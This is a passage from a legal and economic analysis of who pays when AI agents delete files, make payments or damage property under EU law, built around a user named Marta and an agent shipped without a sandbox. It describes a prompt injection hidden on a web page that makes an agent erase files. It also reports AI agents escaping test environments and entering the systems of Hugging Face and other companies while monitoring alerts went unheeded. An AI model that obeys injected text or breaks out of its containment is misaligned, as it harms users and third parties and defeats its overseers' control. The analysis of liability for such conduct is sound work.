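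Compliance is still good evidence. It prevents the claimant from relying on a breach of the Act, and a careful risk assessment can explain why the vendor chose recoverable deletion over a sandbox. The weight of this evidence depends on who checked compliance. Most vendors will assess their own agents, so their CE marking mainly records their own conclusion. A vendor whose product follows an officially recognised standard would have a stronger case, but cyberresilienceact.eu reported that the Official Journal had cited no such standard under the Act by late July 2026. Even then, following the standard would only create a presumption of conformity with the Act, and a court could still find the product defective.

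### The manufacturer's defences

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product (Article 11(1)(c)). This defence fails if the agent shipped without containment. It matters more for an agent that was safe at first but became dangerous after a model update or after attackers found a way around its filter.

Article 11(2) then removes the defence for most agents. The defence does not apply if the defect results from software, a related service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A vendor that can still issue updates but stops doing so probably remains liable. The defence could still apply if a customer rewrote the agent's code, or if the fault lay in a connector that the vendor never approved.

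#### Undiscoverable defects and unpredictable models

The development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e) protects a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test uses the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the manufacturer knew (recital 52). For an agent that receives updates, the relevant period includes the time the manufacturer controls it, so the defence may no longer apply in 2029 to a defect that nobody could have found in 2027.

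The defence is not available everywhere. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the 1985 directive, and Article 18 lets states keep such rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. States can also introduce new exclusions for specific types of product on public interest grounds.

If the alleged defect is the missing sandbox, the vendor knew about it on the day it shipped the agent. The vendor might argue that nobody could have discovered that the agent would delete these files, because nobody can predict every output of a language model, but that argument is about the harmful command rather than the defect.

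A German case supports rejecting the development risk defence even if the claimant blames the model. In 1995, the Federal Court of Justice considered a mineral water bottle that had exploded because of a fine crack. It rejected the defence because the industry knew that such cracks occurred, even if no inspection could find them all. Vendors likewise know that models sometimes issue destructive commands, though they cannot predict the next one. This unpredictability is a reason to provide containment, which limits the damage even when nobody predicted the mistake.

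The defence is more likely to succeed if the agent had a strong sandbox and an attacker escaped it through a kind of flaw that no researcher had described. Even then, the court would first ask whether the product was defective.

#### Compliance that causes the defect

The defence in Article 11(1)(d) applies only if legal requirements were "precisely the reason" for the defect, according to recital 49. Permission to ship an agent in a certain way is not enough, and neither the directive nor the Act requires a vendor to leave the sandbox off. The closest example is the opt-out from logging that the Act requires. A vendor could invoke the defence if a claimant argued that the opt-out itself was a defect, but the defence would not cover an agent that deleted the files.

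### Attackers and the user's own mistakes

Under Article 13(1), the manufacturer remains fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. Someone who hides a prompt injection on a web page is such a third party, even if nobody identifies them. The manufacturer can seek compensation from the attacker under national law, but it will usually have nobody to sue.

Under Article 13(2), the injured person's own fault can reduce or eliminate her compensation. The directive sets no percentages, so national courts decide how far each side contributed.

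| Conduct | Reduction more likely | Reduction less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a destructive command | A developer approves a prompt that names the folder and warns of permanent deletion | A beginner approves a vague request late in a long session |
| Switching off the sandbox | The user ignores a clear warning to save a few minutes | Ordinary tasks fail with the sandbox on, and the agent suggests turning it off |
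| Skipping an update | The user ignores security notices for months | The user postpones an update by two days, or the notice does not mention security |

Approving a command is careless only if the user had a fair chance to understand it. Most of the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through, so it is hard to blame a photographer for the same failure, although a common mistake can still be negligent. If the prompt described family photos as "duplicates", the user's approval would give the vendor almost no defence.

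If the user switched off the sandbox, the agent may not have been defective, in which case there is no compensation to reduce. If the agent had another defect, such as permanent deletion without a warning, the court must ask whether switching off the sandbox contributed to the loss. It did not if the sandbox would have allowed the same deletion.

The directive gives skipping an update as an example of negligence (recital 55). Skipping one can also give the vendor a complete defence if the defect arose after launch and the vendor had supplied the fix, because installing it was then outside the vendor's control (recital 51). If the defect was present at launch, the vendor cannot use that defence and can ask only for reduced liability. Where the Act's rule on automatic updates applies, users will usually miss a fix only if they postpone it or opt out.

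A defendant will probably also argue that the claimant should have kept a backup. German courts have expected businesses to back up their data, but it is less clear how much they would expect of someone with a family laptop.

Marta's mistakes do not reduce her sister's compensation unless the sister is legally responsible for Marta, because Marta is a third party under Article 13(1) in the sister's claim. Two people who lose files to the same command can therefore recover different shares of their losses.

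### Time limits and contract terms

An injured person has three years to start proceedings (Article 16). The period begins when she knows or should know about the damage, the defect and the identity of a company she can hold liable. If an agent corrupts old photos without any warning, the owner may not open them for years, and the period would usually not start before then. National rules on pausing the period, for example during negotiations, still apply.

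Article 17 also sets a final limit of ten years from the date the company placed the product on the market, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. Only a substantial modification restarts the ten years. If all copies of a software version share one launch date, someone who downloads it in its ninth year has little more than a year of protection. Starting proceedings in time preserves the claim, but the text leaves some doubt about whether suing the integrator also preserves a claim against the vendor.

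Article 15 bans contractual limits on liability to the injured person, so a clause that supplies the agent "as is" or caps compensation at a month's subscription has no effect on a claim under the directive. The same should apply to a checkbox by which the user accepts all consequences of the agent's actions. Ticking the box can be evidence of the user's own fault, but it cannot waive the claim. The parties can probably still settle after the damage, since otherwise they could never end a dispute by agreement.

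Recital 56 of the new directive rules out national caps on liability. Germany's 1989 act had one, which limited a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect to €85 million.

### Marta's claim in court

Marta sues the integrator in a German local court, where she does not need a lawyer. She claims €600, the part of her recovery bill for the family photos. Her evidence is the invoice, a technician's report and screenshots showing that the sandbox is off in a fresh installation. This should make her claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure. She asks for the agent's log, the risk assessment and records of similar complaints.

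In version A, the log shows that the agent mistook two similarly named folders for duplicates and permanently deleted one. The integrator argues that Marta asked for a cleanup and that all models make mistakes. She probably cannot rely on a breach of the Act, because it is uncertain whether the Act applies to mistakes, and the judge may hesitate to call the deletion an obvious malfunction. She can instead prove the defect directly by showing that the agent had no bin or working copy. The court can then presume that this defect caused the loss, and the integrator cannot show that the photos would have been lost even with a bin.

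None of the defences in Article 11 applies, because the agent already deleted files permanently when it was launched and everybody involved knew it. The remaining dispute is about Marta's missing backup. She will probably win the full €600, but would receive €450 if the judge reduced her compensation by a quarter.

In version B, the log contains the hidden text from the web page, followed by the command to erase her files. The Act applies in full to this agent, which came onto the market in 2028. Marta shows that the agent shipped with an insecure default and that the requirement for a secure default is meant to protect data from this kind of manipulation, so the court presumes a defect. The integrator's tests of the model's resistance to injections are unlikely to rebut the presumption. The stranger's part in the attack does not reduce the award, so Marta is again likely to receive €600,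 subject to the same argument about the backup.

If the log is missing, the court may never learn which version happened. Marta can still win by relying on the permanent deletion, since a bin the agent could not empty would have saved the photos in either version. Her sister can make the same argument for her €400.

The amounts are small compared with the cost of proof. A court-appointed expert could easily charge more than €600, and in Germany the losing side generally pays. The disclosed settings and log might make an expert unnecessary, but Marta has to decide whether to sue before she sees them.

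## Claims under contract, negligence and other laws

A company cannot claim for its own losses under the EU's Product Liability Directive, and nobody can use it to claim for lost professional data or a payment sent to the wrong person. Those losses fall under contract, negligence, data protection and payment law, much of which differs between countries. Customers often have their best claim in contract because it covers purely financial loss, but the vendor's terms usually cap the amount. People without a contract generally have to prove that someone was careless.

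### A business's contract with its vendor

If an agent erases a company's order database, the company can sue the vendor for breach of contract. Under section 280(1) of the German Civil Code, the company must prove the breach and the loss, and the vendor must then show that it was not at fault. Damages include the cost of restoring the data and lost profit (section 252).

Liability for breach of contract depends heavily on what the vendor promised. If the contract describes the agent as experimental and instructs customers to run it on an isolated machine, one wrong deletion may not be a breach. A vendor that promised a sandbox but delivered one that fails to start has a much weaker defence.

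Even a strong claim may be worth little if the contract caps liability. The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 limited liability, with some exceptions, to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Both also excluded indirect losses. Microsoft's standard customer agreement used the same 12-month limit for subscriptions. Under such a cap, a firm that pays €200 a month could recover at most €2,400, even if the agent had cost it €80,000 in lost orders.

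German courts do not always enforce such caps, because they review standard terms even between businesses. Under section 307 of the Civil Code and the case law on it, a vendor cannot use standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence. The vendor also cannot use them to limit damages for breaching an essential contractual duty to less than the foreseeable loss typical of that kind of contract, which may far exceed a year's fees. If a court rejects a clause, it applies the statute, which has no cap, rather than reducing the clause to what the law allows. A cap that two companies have genuinely negotiated is much safer, though section 276(3) still prevents a company from excluding liability for intentional harm in advance.

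French courts have been more tolerant of liability caps. In *Faurecia v Oracle* (2010), the Court of Cassation upheld a cap in a software contract even though Oracle had not delivered the promised version, because the cap did not empty Oracle's main obligation of its substance. Under Article 3 of the Rome I Regulation, a vendor can also choose the law that governs the contract, and it has reason to choose one that enforces caps.

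Marta can claim in contract for her client files because she bought the bundle from the integrator. If she lost €4,000 in fees when the agent deleted the files, and she pays €20 a month, a liability cap of 12 months' payments would limit her claim to €240. If a German court rejects the cap, she can claim the full €4,000, less a reduction for having no backup, which could be large for business files.

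Her clients may also sue her. She owed them photographs, and section 280(1) presumes she was at fault for not delivering them. Whatever she has to pay them becomes part of her own loss, which she can try to recover from the integrator.

### A consumer's rights against the seller

The Digital Content Directive, Directive (EU) 2019/770, gives consumers rights against a trader that supplies faulty software or digital services. It applies if the consumer pays or, in most cases, provides personal data instead (Article 3(1)), so it can cover an AI agent offered free of charge. The consumer's claim is against the trader that made the contract, even if another company developed the software.

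Article 8 requires the software to be fit for its usual purposes and as secure as consumers can reasonably expect. The trader must also supply the updates needed to keep it that way. A household agent that permanently deletes files it misread arguably fails this test, for much the same reasons that it may be defective under product liability law.

A trader can depart from the standard only if it specifically tells the consumer which characteristic falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this (Article 8(5)). Mentioning the disabled sandbox on page 14 of the terms would not be enough, but a separate screen with its own tick box might meet the requirement if it states that the agent can erase any file on the computer.

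The consumer can ask the trader to fix the software. If that fails, she can claim a price reduction or end the contract (Article 14). The trader generally has to prove that the software conformed, for the whole contract period for a subscription and for the first year after a one-off supply (Article 12). If an update removes a sandbox and makes the product noticeably worse, the consumer may also be able to end the contract under Article 19.

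These remedies concern the software and its price, so they do little for someone who has lost files worth far more than the subscription. Article 3(10) leaves damages to national law. German law allows them under section 327i of the Civil Code, and fault is again presumed. A consumer may therefore recover losses that product liability excludes, such as a late fee after an agent failed to pay a bill.

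Marta may not count as a consumer, because she uses the bundle for both work and family life. The directive lets member states decide how to treat mixed purposes, and under section 13 of the German Civil Code the predominant purpose is decisive. If she mostly uses the bundle to tidy client folders, she has to rely on the ordinary contract rules. Her sister has no contract with the integrator, so she has no claim under this directive.

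### Data protection claims

Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right to compensation for material and non-material damage caused by a breach of the regulation. This can help with leaks, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover a leak alone, and with deletions, because Article 4(12) of the GDPR treats the accidental destruction or loss of personal data as a personal data breach.

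The claim can be brought only against a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, or a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. A clinic that lets an agent sort patient files is a controller. A vendor that only supplies software running on the clinic's computers may be neither, but it will often become a processor if the agent sends patient data to the vendor's servers.

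A person claiming compensation under the GDPR must show an infringement, damage and a causal link. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that an infringement alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about hacked tax records, it held that a successful attack alone does not prove inadequate security, but the controller must prove that its security measures were appropriate. A business whose agent leaked customer records after a prompt injection would have to explain why the agent could both read those records and send data to an unknown website.

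Awards tend to be small. In a 2024 case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of personal data can itself be damage, and indicated that around €100 might be appropriate compensation. That amount is hardly worth a lawsuit for one person, but at that rate a leak affecting 50,000 people could cost a company €5 million.

Article 82 of the GDPR might entitle Marta's sister to compensation for distress, which German product liability law probably would not provide. Under the household exemption in Article 2(2)(c), Marta's private use of the drive does not make her a controller, but the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for such use, according to recital 18. If the integrator hosts the shared drive and failed to secure it properly, the sister could claim for the loss of photographs of herself. She would still have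 to prove actual distress, not just that the photographs were deleted.

### Payments an agent makes

JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their bank credentials will bear the resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The bank also blocks outside agents from logging in to customer accounts. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called such access "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026).

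An EU bank could not shift losses to consumers just by issuing a warning. Under the Payment Services Directive, Directive (EU) 2015/2366, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it (Article 64). The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day (Article 73), and it cannot contract out of these rules to a consumer's disadvantage (Article 107(3)). Businesses have weaker protection because Article 61 lets them agree to waive several of the rules.

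The user must notify the bank without undue delay and within 13 months. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or failed through gross negligence to protect her credentials (Article 74). The table applies these rules to four cases that no court appears to have decided yet.

| What happens | The consumer's likely position towards the bank |
|---|---|
| She confirms a payment on her phone without noticing that the agent entered €800 instead of €80 | No refund, because she authorised it |
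| The agent obeys a prompt injection and pays a stranger with her saved credentials | Refund, unless the bank proves gross negligence or fraud |
| The agent ignores a spending limit that she gave only to the agent | Contestable, because she let the agent pay but not that much |
| She approves a card payment without an exact amount, and the shop charges far more than she could reasonably expect | Refund under Article 76 if she asks within eight weeks |

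The second case will often depend on whether the customer was grossly negligent in giving the agent a bank password. Banks can point to terms that forbid sharing it. The customer can reply that sharing credentials is not always careless, because the directive lets people use them through licensed payment services. That reply is weaker if the agent's vendor has no licence.

Banks must also require strong authentication for most online payments, usually through a second device, and the confirmation must be linked to the amount and the recipient (Article 97). A bank that skips this step bears the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the payer acted fraudulently (Article 74(2)). Strong authentication makes it harder for an agent to empty an account unnoticed, though people may approve payments as carelessly as they approve an agent's commands. EU lawmakers reached a political agreement in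 November 2025 on a regulation to replace these rules, so a payment in 2028 could fall under different ones.

Limiting an agent's permissions avoids much of the dispute. The German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026, but Hong reports that users had to approve trades and that the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

If the agent bought the wrong thing from an online shop, returning it is often the easier remedy. Article 9 of the Consumer Rights Directive (2011/83/EU) lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Exceptions include custom-made goods and hotel bookings for specific dates, so an agent that books travel can easily make a purchase the consumer has no right to withdraw from.

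### People and businesses that run an agent carelessly

A person who merely runs an agent is usually not a manufacturer, but can still be liable for the harm it does to others. In Germany, they are generally liable only if they were careless, while French law can make someone liable for harm caused by a thing in their keeping even if they were not careless.

In the earlier example, an agent turned off a family's heating, so a pipe burst and ruined the neighbour's ceiling. Under section 823(1) of the German Civil Code, the neighbour must show that the family intentionally or negligently damaged the ceiling. Leaving an agent free to switch off the heating in freezing weather, with no minimum temperature set, could well be negligent. If the family had set a minimum and the agent got around it through an unknown bug, the neighbour would probably have to sue the manufacturer instead.

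Under Article 1242 of the French Civil Code, the neighbour would not need to prove carelessness. The Court of Cassation established in *Jand'heur* (1930) that the keeper of a thing is liable for damage it causes, even if the thing had no defect and the keeper did nothing wrong. The keeper can escape liability by proving an external cause that was unforeseeable and unavoidable. In *Franck* (1941), the court defined the keeper as whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing, and held that the owner of a stolen car was no longer its keeper. The family is the keeper of its heating system and pipes, so it would probably be liable whatever the agent did.

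Deleted files are harder to fit into the French rule, because it is uncertain whether software counts as a "thing". Even if it does, the user may not control it in the required sense. After oxygen cylinders exploded, the Court of Cassation held in the *Liquid Oxygen* case (1956) that lower courts must consider whether the person holding a thing could control its internal condition. Later decisions built on this by distinguishing the keeper of a thing's behaviour from the keeper of its structure, who may still be the manufacturer. A user chooses the agent's task and folder, but a vendor that can change the model overnight looks more like the keeper of the agent's structure.

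In German law, section 823(1) protects property and similar rights, but not wealth in general. German courts have treated the deletion of files from someone's own disk as damage to property. Someone who keeps files on another company's server does not own the disk, and lawyers disagree about whether the data themselves have the same protection. Marta's sister could face this problem if she sued Marta. She would also have to show that Marta was careless, which is doubtful if Marta did not know that the bundle gave the agent access to the shared drive.

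A business can also sue an agent's manufacturer in negligence, even if the two have no contract. In the *Chicken Plague* case (1968), a contaminated vaccine killed a farmer's hens. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that once the farmer had shown that the vaccine was defective, the manufacturer had to prove that it was not at fault. The same rule could help a company whose machinery an agent has wrecked. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the rule covers professional property, but it does not cover purely financial loss.

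#### When a company blames its software

Courts have been reluctant to let companies blame their automated systems. In 2012, in a dispute over an airline's online booking form, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a computer-generated statement counts as a statement by the company using the computer. If a shop's AI agent accepts an order, the shop has therefore probably accepted it, though it may be able to cancel the contract for mistake, depending on what went wrong.

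In 2024, the Regional Court of Kiel applied similar reasoning to harm outside a contract. A business information service had used software to process public notices, and an error led it to publish a false statement that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The service argued that the error had occurred automatically, but the court held it responsible because it had chosen to use the software and publish the results. However, the case was mainly about an order to stop publishing the statement, which does not require proof of fault, unlike a claim for damages under section 823(1). The Court of Justice of the EU has not yet decided who must pay when a company's AI agent damages someone else's property.

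### How safety duties affect the standard of care

Negligence depends on what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done, and safety rules help courts decide this. Breaching a statute can have a stronger effect. Under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, a person who culpably breaches a law intended to protect others must compensate them, including for purely financial loss if the law aims to prevent it. French courts usually treat a breach of a statutory duty as a fault in itself.

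The AI Act sets the most detailed duties for professional users, but only for high-risk systems. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider. The European Commission confirms in its online guidance that the Act's rules for AI systems also apply to agents. Lawyers have yet to settle whether Article 26 is a protective law under section 823(2).

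The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. A recruiter whose agent deletes applications in early 2027 would not breach Article 26. A court could still consult the article as a description of sensible practice, though the recruiter would answer that legislators had deliberately given recruiters more time.

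Most agents that tidy files or answer email are not high-risk under the AI Act, so courts will have to look elsewhere for the standard of care. The vendor's safety advice is an obvious place to start. A business that ignored instructions to use a separate folder and keep backups would find it hard to show that it took reasonable care. Courts could also look to the GDPR's security rules and the NIS2 directive, which apply to many businesses. They will expect more of skilled users. A software company that gives an agent the password to its clients' live databases has much less excuse than a family that clicks "yes" during installation.

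### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Even if the Product Liability Directive had already applied, Hugging Face could not have claimed under it because it is a company. Its data were also used for professional purposes, and its main costs were probably for investigation and repair.

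To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would need to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a loss that the law compensates. A court could fairly easily find a duty to keep dangerous tests away from other people's computers. The main dispute would be over what OpenAI should have foreseen and how well it had prepared.

Considerable evidence bears on foreseeability. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided not to stop the evaluation. An internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission about a month earlier. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but called this hindsight. It can also argue that it kept the models in what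 it described as a highly isolated environment. The court would then have to decide whether the isolation was good enough for the models OpenAI was testing.

OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the activity. But California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). If the attorney general is right, this supports an argument that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

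California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was foreseeable and that the company had created a public nuisance and misled the public about its testing. The complaint cites more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of agents in testing. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab faces. Other labs have had similar incidents. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies. But a common failing can still be negligent, and each incident makes later ones more foreseeable.

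OpenAI could also argue that the agents acted on their own. Germany and France have no statute that rules out this defence, but the Kiel judgment suggests that a German court would not find it persuasive. A California law in force since January prevents a defendant that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a suit by the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology that relies on this law.

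#### Which country's law would apply

If an EU court heard a claim by Hugging Face, it would determine the applicable law under the Rome II Regulation, (EC) 864/2007. Under Article 4(1), this is normally the law of the country where the damage occurred, not where the careless act took place or where the victim felt the financial consequences. In a break-in to computer systems, the damage might occur where the servers are or where the company manages the affected business. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and an office in Paris, so the first difficulty would be identifying where the damage occurred.

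Two companies from the same country normally fall under that country's law (Article 4(2)), but Article 25 treats each US state with its own liability rules as a separate country, so New York and California would count as two. A court could also apply the law of a country with a manifestly closer connection to the case (Article 4(3)). An American court would use its own rules to decide which law applies, and California's seems a likely result because OpenAI is based there.

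Which country's law applies matters because the laws cover different losses. French law can compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness, while German law would require damage to property, a targeted interference with the business or the breach of a protective statute. German law has a clearer connection to another of the incidents, since the complaint lists the German site DseWiki among those that OpenAI's agents had affected earlier. If the site's operator suffered damage in Germany, German law would probably apply under Article 4(1).

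Individuals may have separate data protection claims. According to Stanciuc, California alleges that OpenAI's agents reached some organisations' employee records, including names, birth dates and addresses. An affected employee in the EU could try to sue OpenAI under Article 82 of the GDPR. The employee would first have to show that the regulation applies to a test conducted in the United States and that OpenAI was a controller of records it did not intend to collect.

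### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the first questions cover security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had judged that the documents the companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient.

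By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that they could begin in December or slip to January, while a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Fines under Article 101 of the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but none of this money would go to Hugging Face.

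The companies' best defence may be Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. He thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape during development as putting it into service.

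An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews a narrower reading of the exemption, in which the Commission will not police the testing phase itself, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The official thought this had happened with Hugging Face, and Euronews reported that the incident affected customers in the EU.

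The comparison explains why the Commission wants the power, but Article 2(8) does not mention escapes. Its last sentence excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, conducted outside a laboratory to gather data. An accident during a laboratory test does not fit that definition well.

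The Commission has a stronger argument based on what else the models were used for. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, even if the company never sells it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that the Act excludes models kept in-house. A separate exemption in Article 2(6), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers models put into service only for scientific research. It would not obviously cover a model that a company also used for its ordinary work.

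The Article 2(8) exemption may also depend on which model was being tested. In its account, OpenAI names two, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it never intended to release. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption would not cover tests of it, because they no longer came before its release. But OpenAI attributes the main role to the unreleased model in its technical report. Scannell's reading seems closer to the text for a model that was only ever under test, and the Commission's position is better for one already in use.

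OpenAI reported the events to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this but may not require companies to report future incidents of the same kind. A finding that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the Act could help a civil claimant prove fault. If the Act's research exemption applied, that would not excuse either company from negligence, because national liability law has no general exception for research.

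### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims like these easier to prove. The Commission proposed it in 2022 alongside the new Product Liability Directive, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. Companies as well as individuals could have relied on it, whereas only individuals can claim under product liability law.

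The proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases it would have required them to presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did or failed to do. The claimant would still have had to prove the fault, or persuade a court to presume it because the defendant withheld evidence. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption of causation would have applied only if the link was excessively difficult to prove. National law would still have determined which losses could be compensated.

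Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament was divided in October 2026 over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability directive. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be held responsible for harm, as makers of other products are. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call dangerous junk, not innovation. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development.

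Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, opposed new rules. She argued that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which do not yet apply, and that Europe needs less regulation. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute counts Axel Voss, another centre-right member, among those who see gaps in the current law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

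Van Sparrentak's comparison works less well for individuals than it did a few years ago, because the new Product Liability Directive already treats a defective agent much like a defective charger. It works better for businesses and for harm done during testing, which the directive mostly does not cover. The AI Act regulates the most powerful models, as Kokalari says, but it gives the people they harm no right to compensation. Restoring the 2022 text would not fully close the gap. Hugging Face can already trace the intrusion to OpenAI's agents, so a presumption about causation would help it little, and it would still have to prove that OpenAI had been careless.

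## Whether the rules reward sandboxing by default

The EU rules give vendors some reason to ship agents with the sandbox on, but having to compensate people for deleted files is only a small part of that reason. Few victims have a claim worth bringing, so vendors pay for only a small part of the damage a sandbox would prevent. The Cyber Resilience Act, injury claims and vendors' own commercial interests are stronger incentives.

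### When liability makes companies careful

In the economic theory of liability, a company weighs the cost of a precaution against the compensation it expects to pay. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) writes x for spending on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h for the harm an accident causes. The level of care that is best for society minimizes x + p(x)h. A company that pays for all the harm it causes has that sum as its expected cost, so it chooses the same level of care out of self-interest.

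A vendor that expects to pay for only a fraction k of the harm it causes will spend less on care than one that expects to pay for all of it. It minimises x + k·p(x)h, where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the probability of harm at that level of spending, and h is the size of the harm. If k is 0.02, a sandbox that prevents €100 of damage saves the vendor only €2 in compensation.

Liability matters less when buyers can see how risky each product is, because they will pay more for a safer one. In Shavell's model, if buyers know only the average risk, a company without liability takes no care, since it cannot charge extra for a precaution buyers cannot see. Families who buy a desktop agent are less informed than programmers and are close to this case, because few of them will check whether a sandbox is on.

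In the model, no-fault liability also makes the price of a product include the harm it causes, so people buy fewer dangerous products. Under a negligence rule, a careful company pays no damages, so the price doesn't include the harm. The Product Liability Directive falls between the two, because a careful vendor pays only if its agent is defective.

### Who can prevent the damage most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, one of the first scholars to apply economics to accident law, wanted no-fault liability to fall on whoever could avoid an accident at the lowest cost. As Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he aimed to minimise the total cost of accidents, precautions, spreading risk and running the legal system.

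The vendor can usually prevent damage to files on the user's computer most easily, because it can change a default once for everybody. If a million users each spent five minutes finding and switching on the sandbox, that would take more than 83,000 hours in total. For online accounts and shared drives, the integrator is often best placed to prevent damage, because it decides what credentials the agent receives. The user knows which files are irreplaceable and can back them up for a few euros a month, but may not realise that the agent puts them at risk.

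Shavell notes that the idea of a single cheapest avoider assumes one party's precaution is enough to prevent the accident. With AI agents, one party's precaution is often not enough, because a sandbox and narrow credentials protect different files.

Uncertainty about who should act can make everyone less careful. *Least-Cost Avoidance*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, analyses accidents that either of two parties could prevent. If the parties cannot tell which of them could do so more cheaply, each invests too little in care, because one party's care also reduces the other's expected liability. A vendor and an integrator could easily underinvest in this way, because neither knows in advance what share of the compensation it will finally bear. A contract that assigns responsibility for the sandbox to one and the credentials to the other would reduce the problem.

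The directive also gives users a reason to be careful, since a court can reduce their compensation if they were at fault. In Shavell's model, no-fault liability combined with such a defence leads both sides to take the right amount of care, provided that courts know what that amount is. A court that expected a beginner to understand shell commands would put too much of the burden on the user.

### A calculation for a million users

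Suppose an agent has a million users and makes a destructive error for 1 in 10,000 of them each year. A sandbox cuts this to 1 in 100,000. The average loss is €2,000. All these figures are invented.

The sandbox cuts destructive errors from 100 to 10 a year and prevents €180,000 of harm. If the directive covers a fifth of that harm, victims could claim €36,000. If they claim a tenth of that amount and always win, the sandbox saves the vendor €3,600 a year.

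A sandbox that costs €50,000 a year would be well worth it for society, but the vendor would lose money on it if lower compensation payments were its only benefit to the vendor. It would prevent 18 cents of harm per user, but save the vendor only about a third of a cent per user in compensation.

The table changes the starting figures. Each row is a separate case, and the last three add a further benefit to the original €3,600.

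| Change | Vendor's yearly saving |
|---|---|
| None | €3,600 |
| Average loss of €500, with only 2% of compensable harm claimed | €180 |
| All harm is compensable | €18,000 |
| Victims claim all compensable harm | €36,000 |
| Errors are ten times as common, with and without the sandbox | €36,000 |
| The vendor avoids a 1% yearly chance of a €1 million fine | €13,600 |
| The vendor avoids a 1% yearly chance of an attack that wipes 50,000 users' files, after which victims claim half the compensable harm | €103,600 |
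| Containment prevents one injury a year, for which the victim would recover €300,000 | €303,600 |

For ordinary deletions, most of the gap between the harm and the vendor's bill comes from the claim rate. Raising that rate to 100% would multiply the saving by ten, while making all harm compensable would multiply it by five. But a single serious injury outweighs any change to the figures for deleted files, so the most important assumption is whether the agent can injure people. A file sandbox would not stop an agent from turning off a frail person's heating, so preventing the injury in the last row requires limits on the devices the agent can control.

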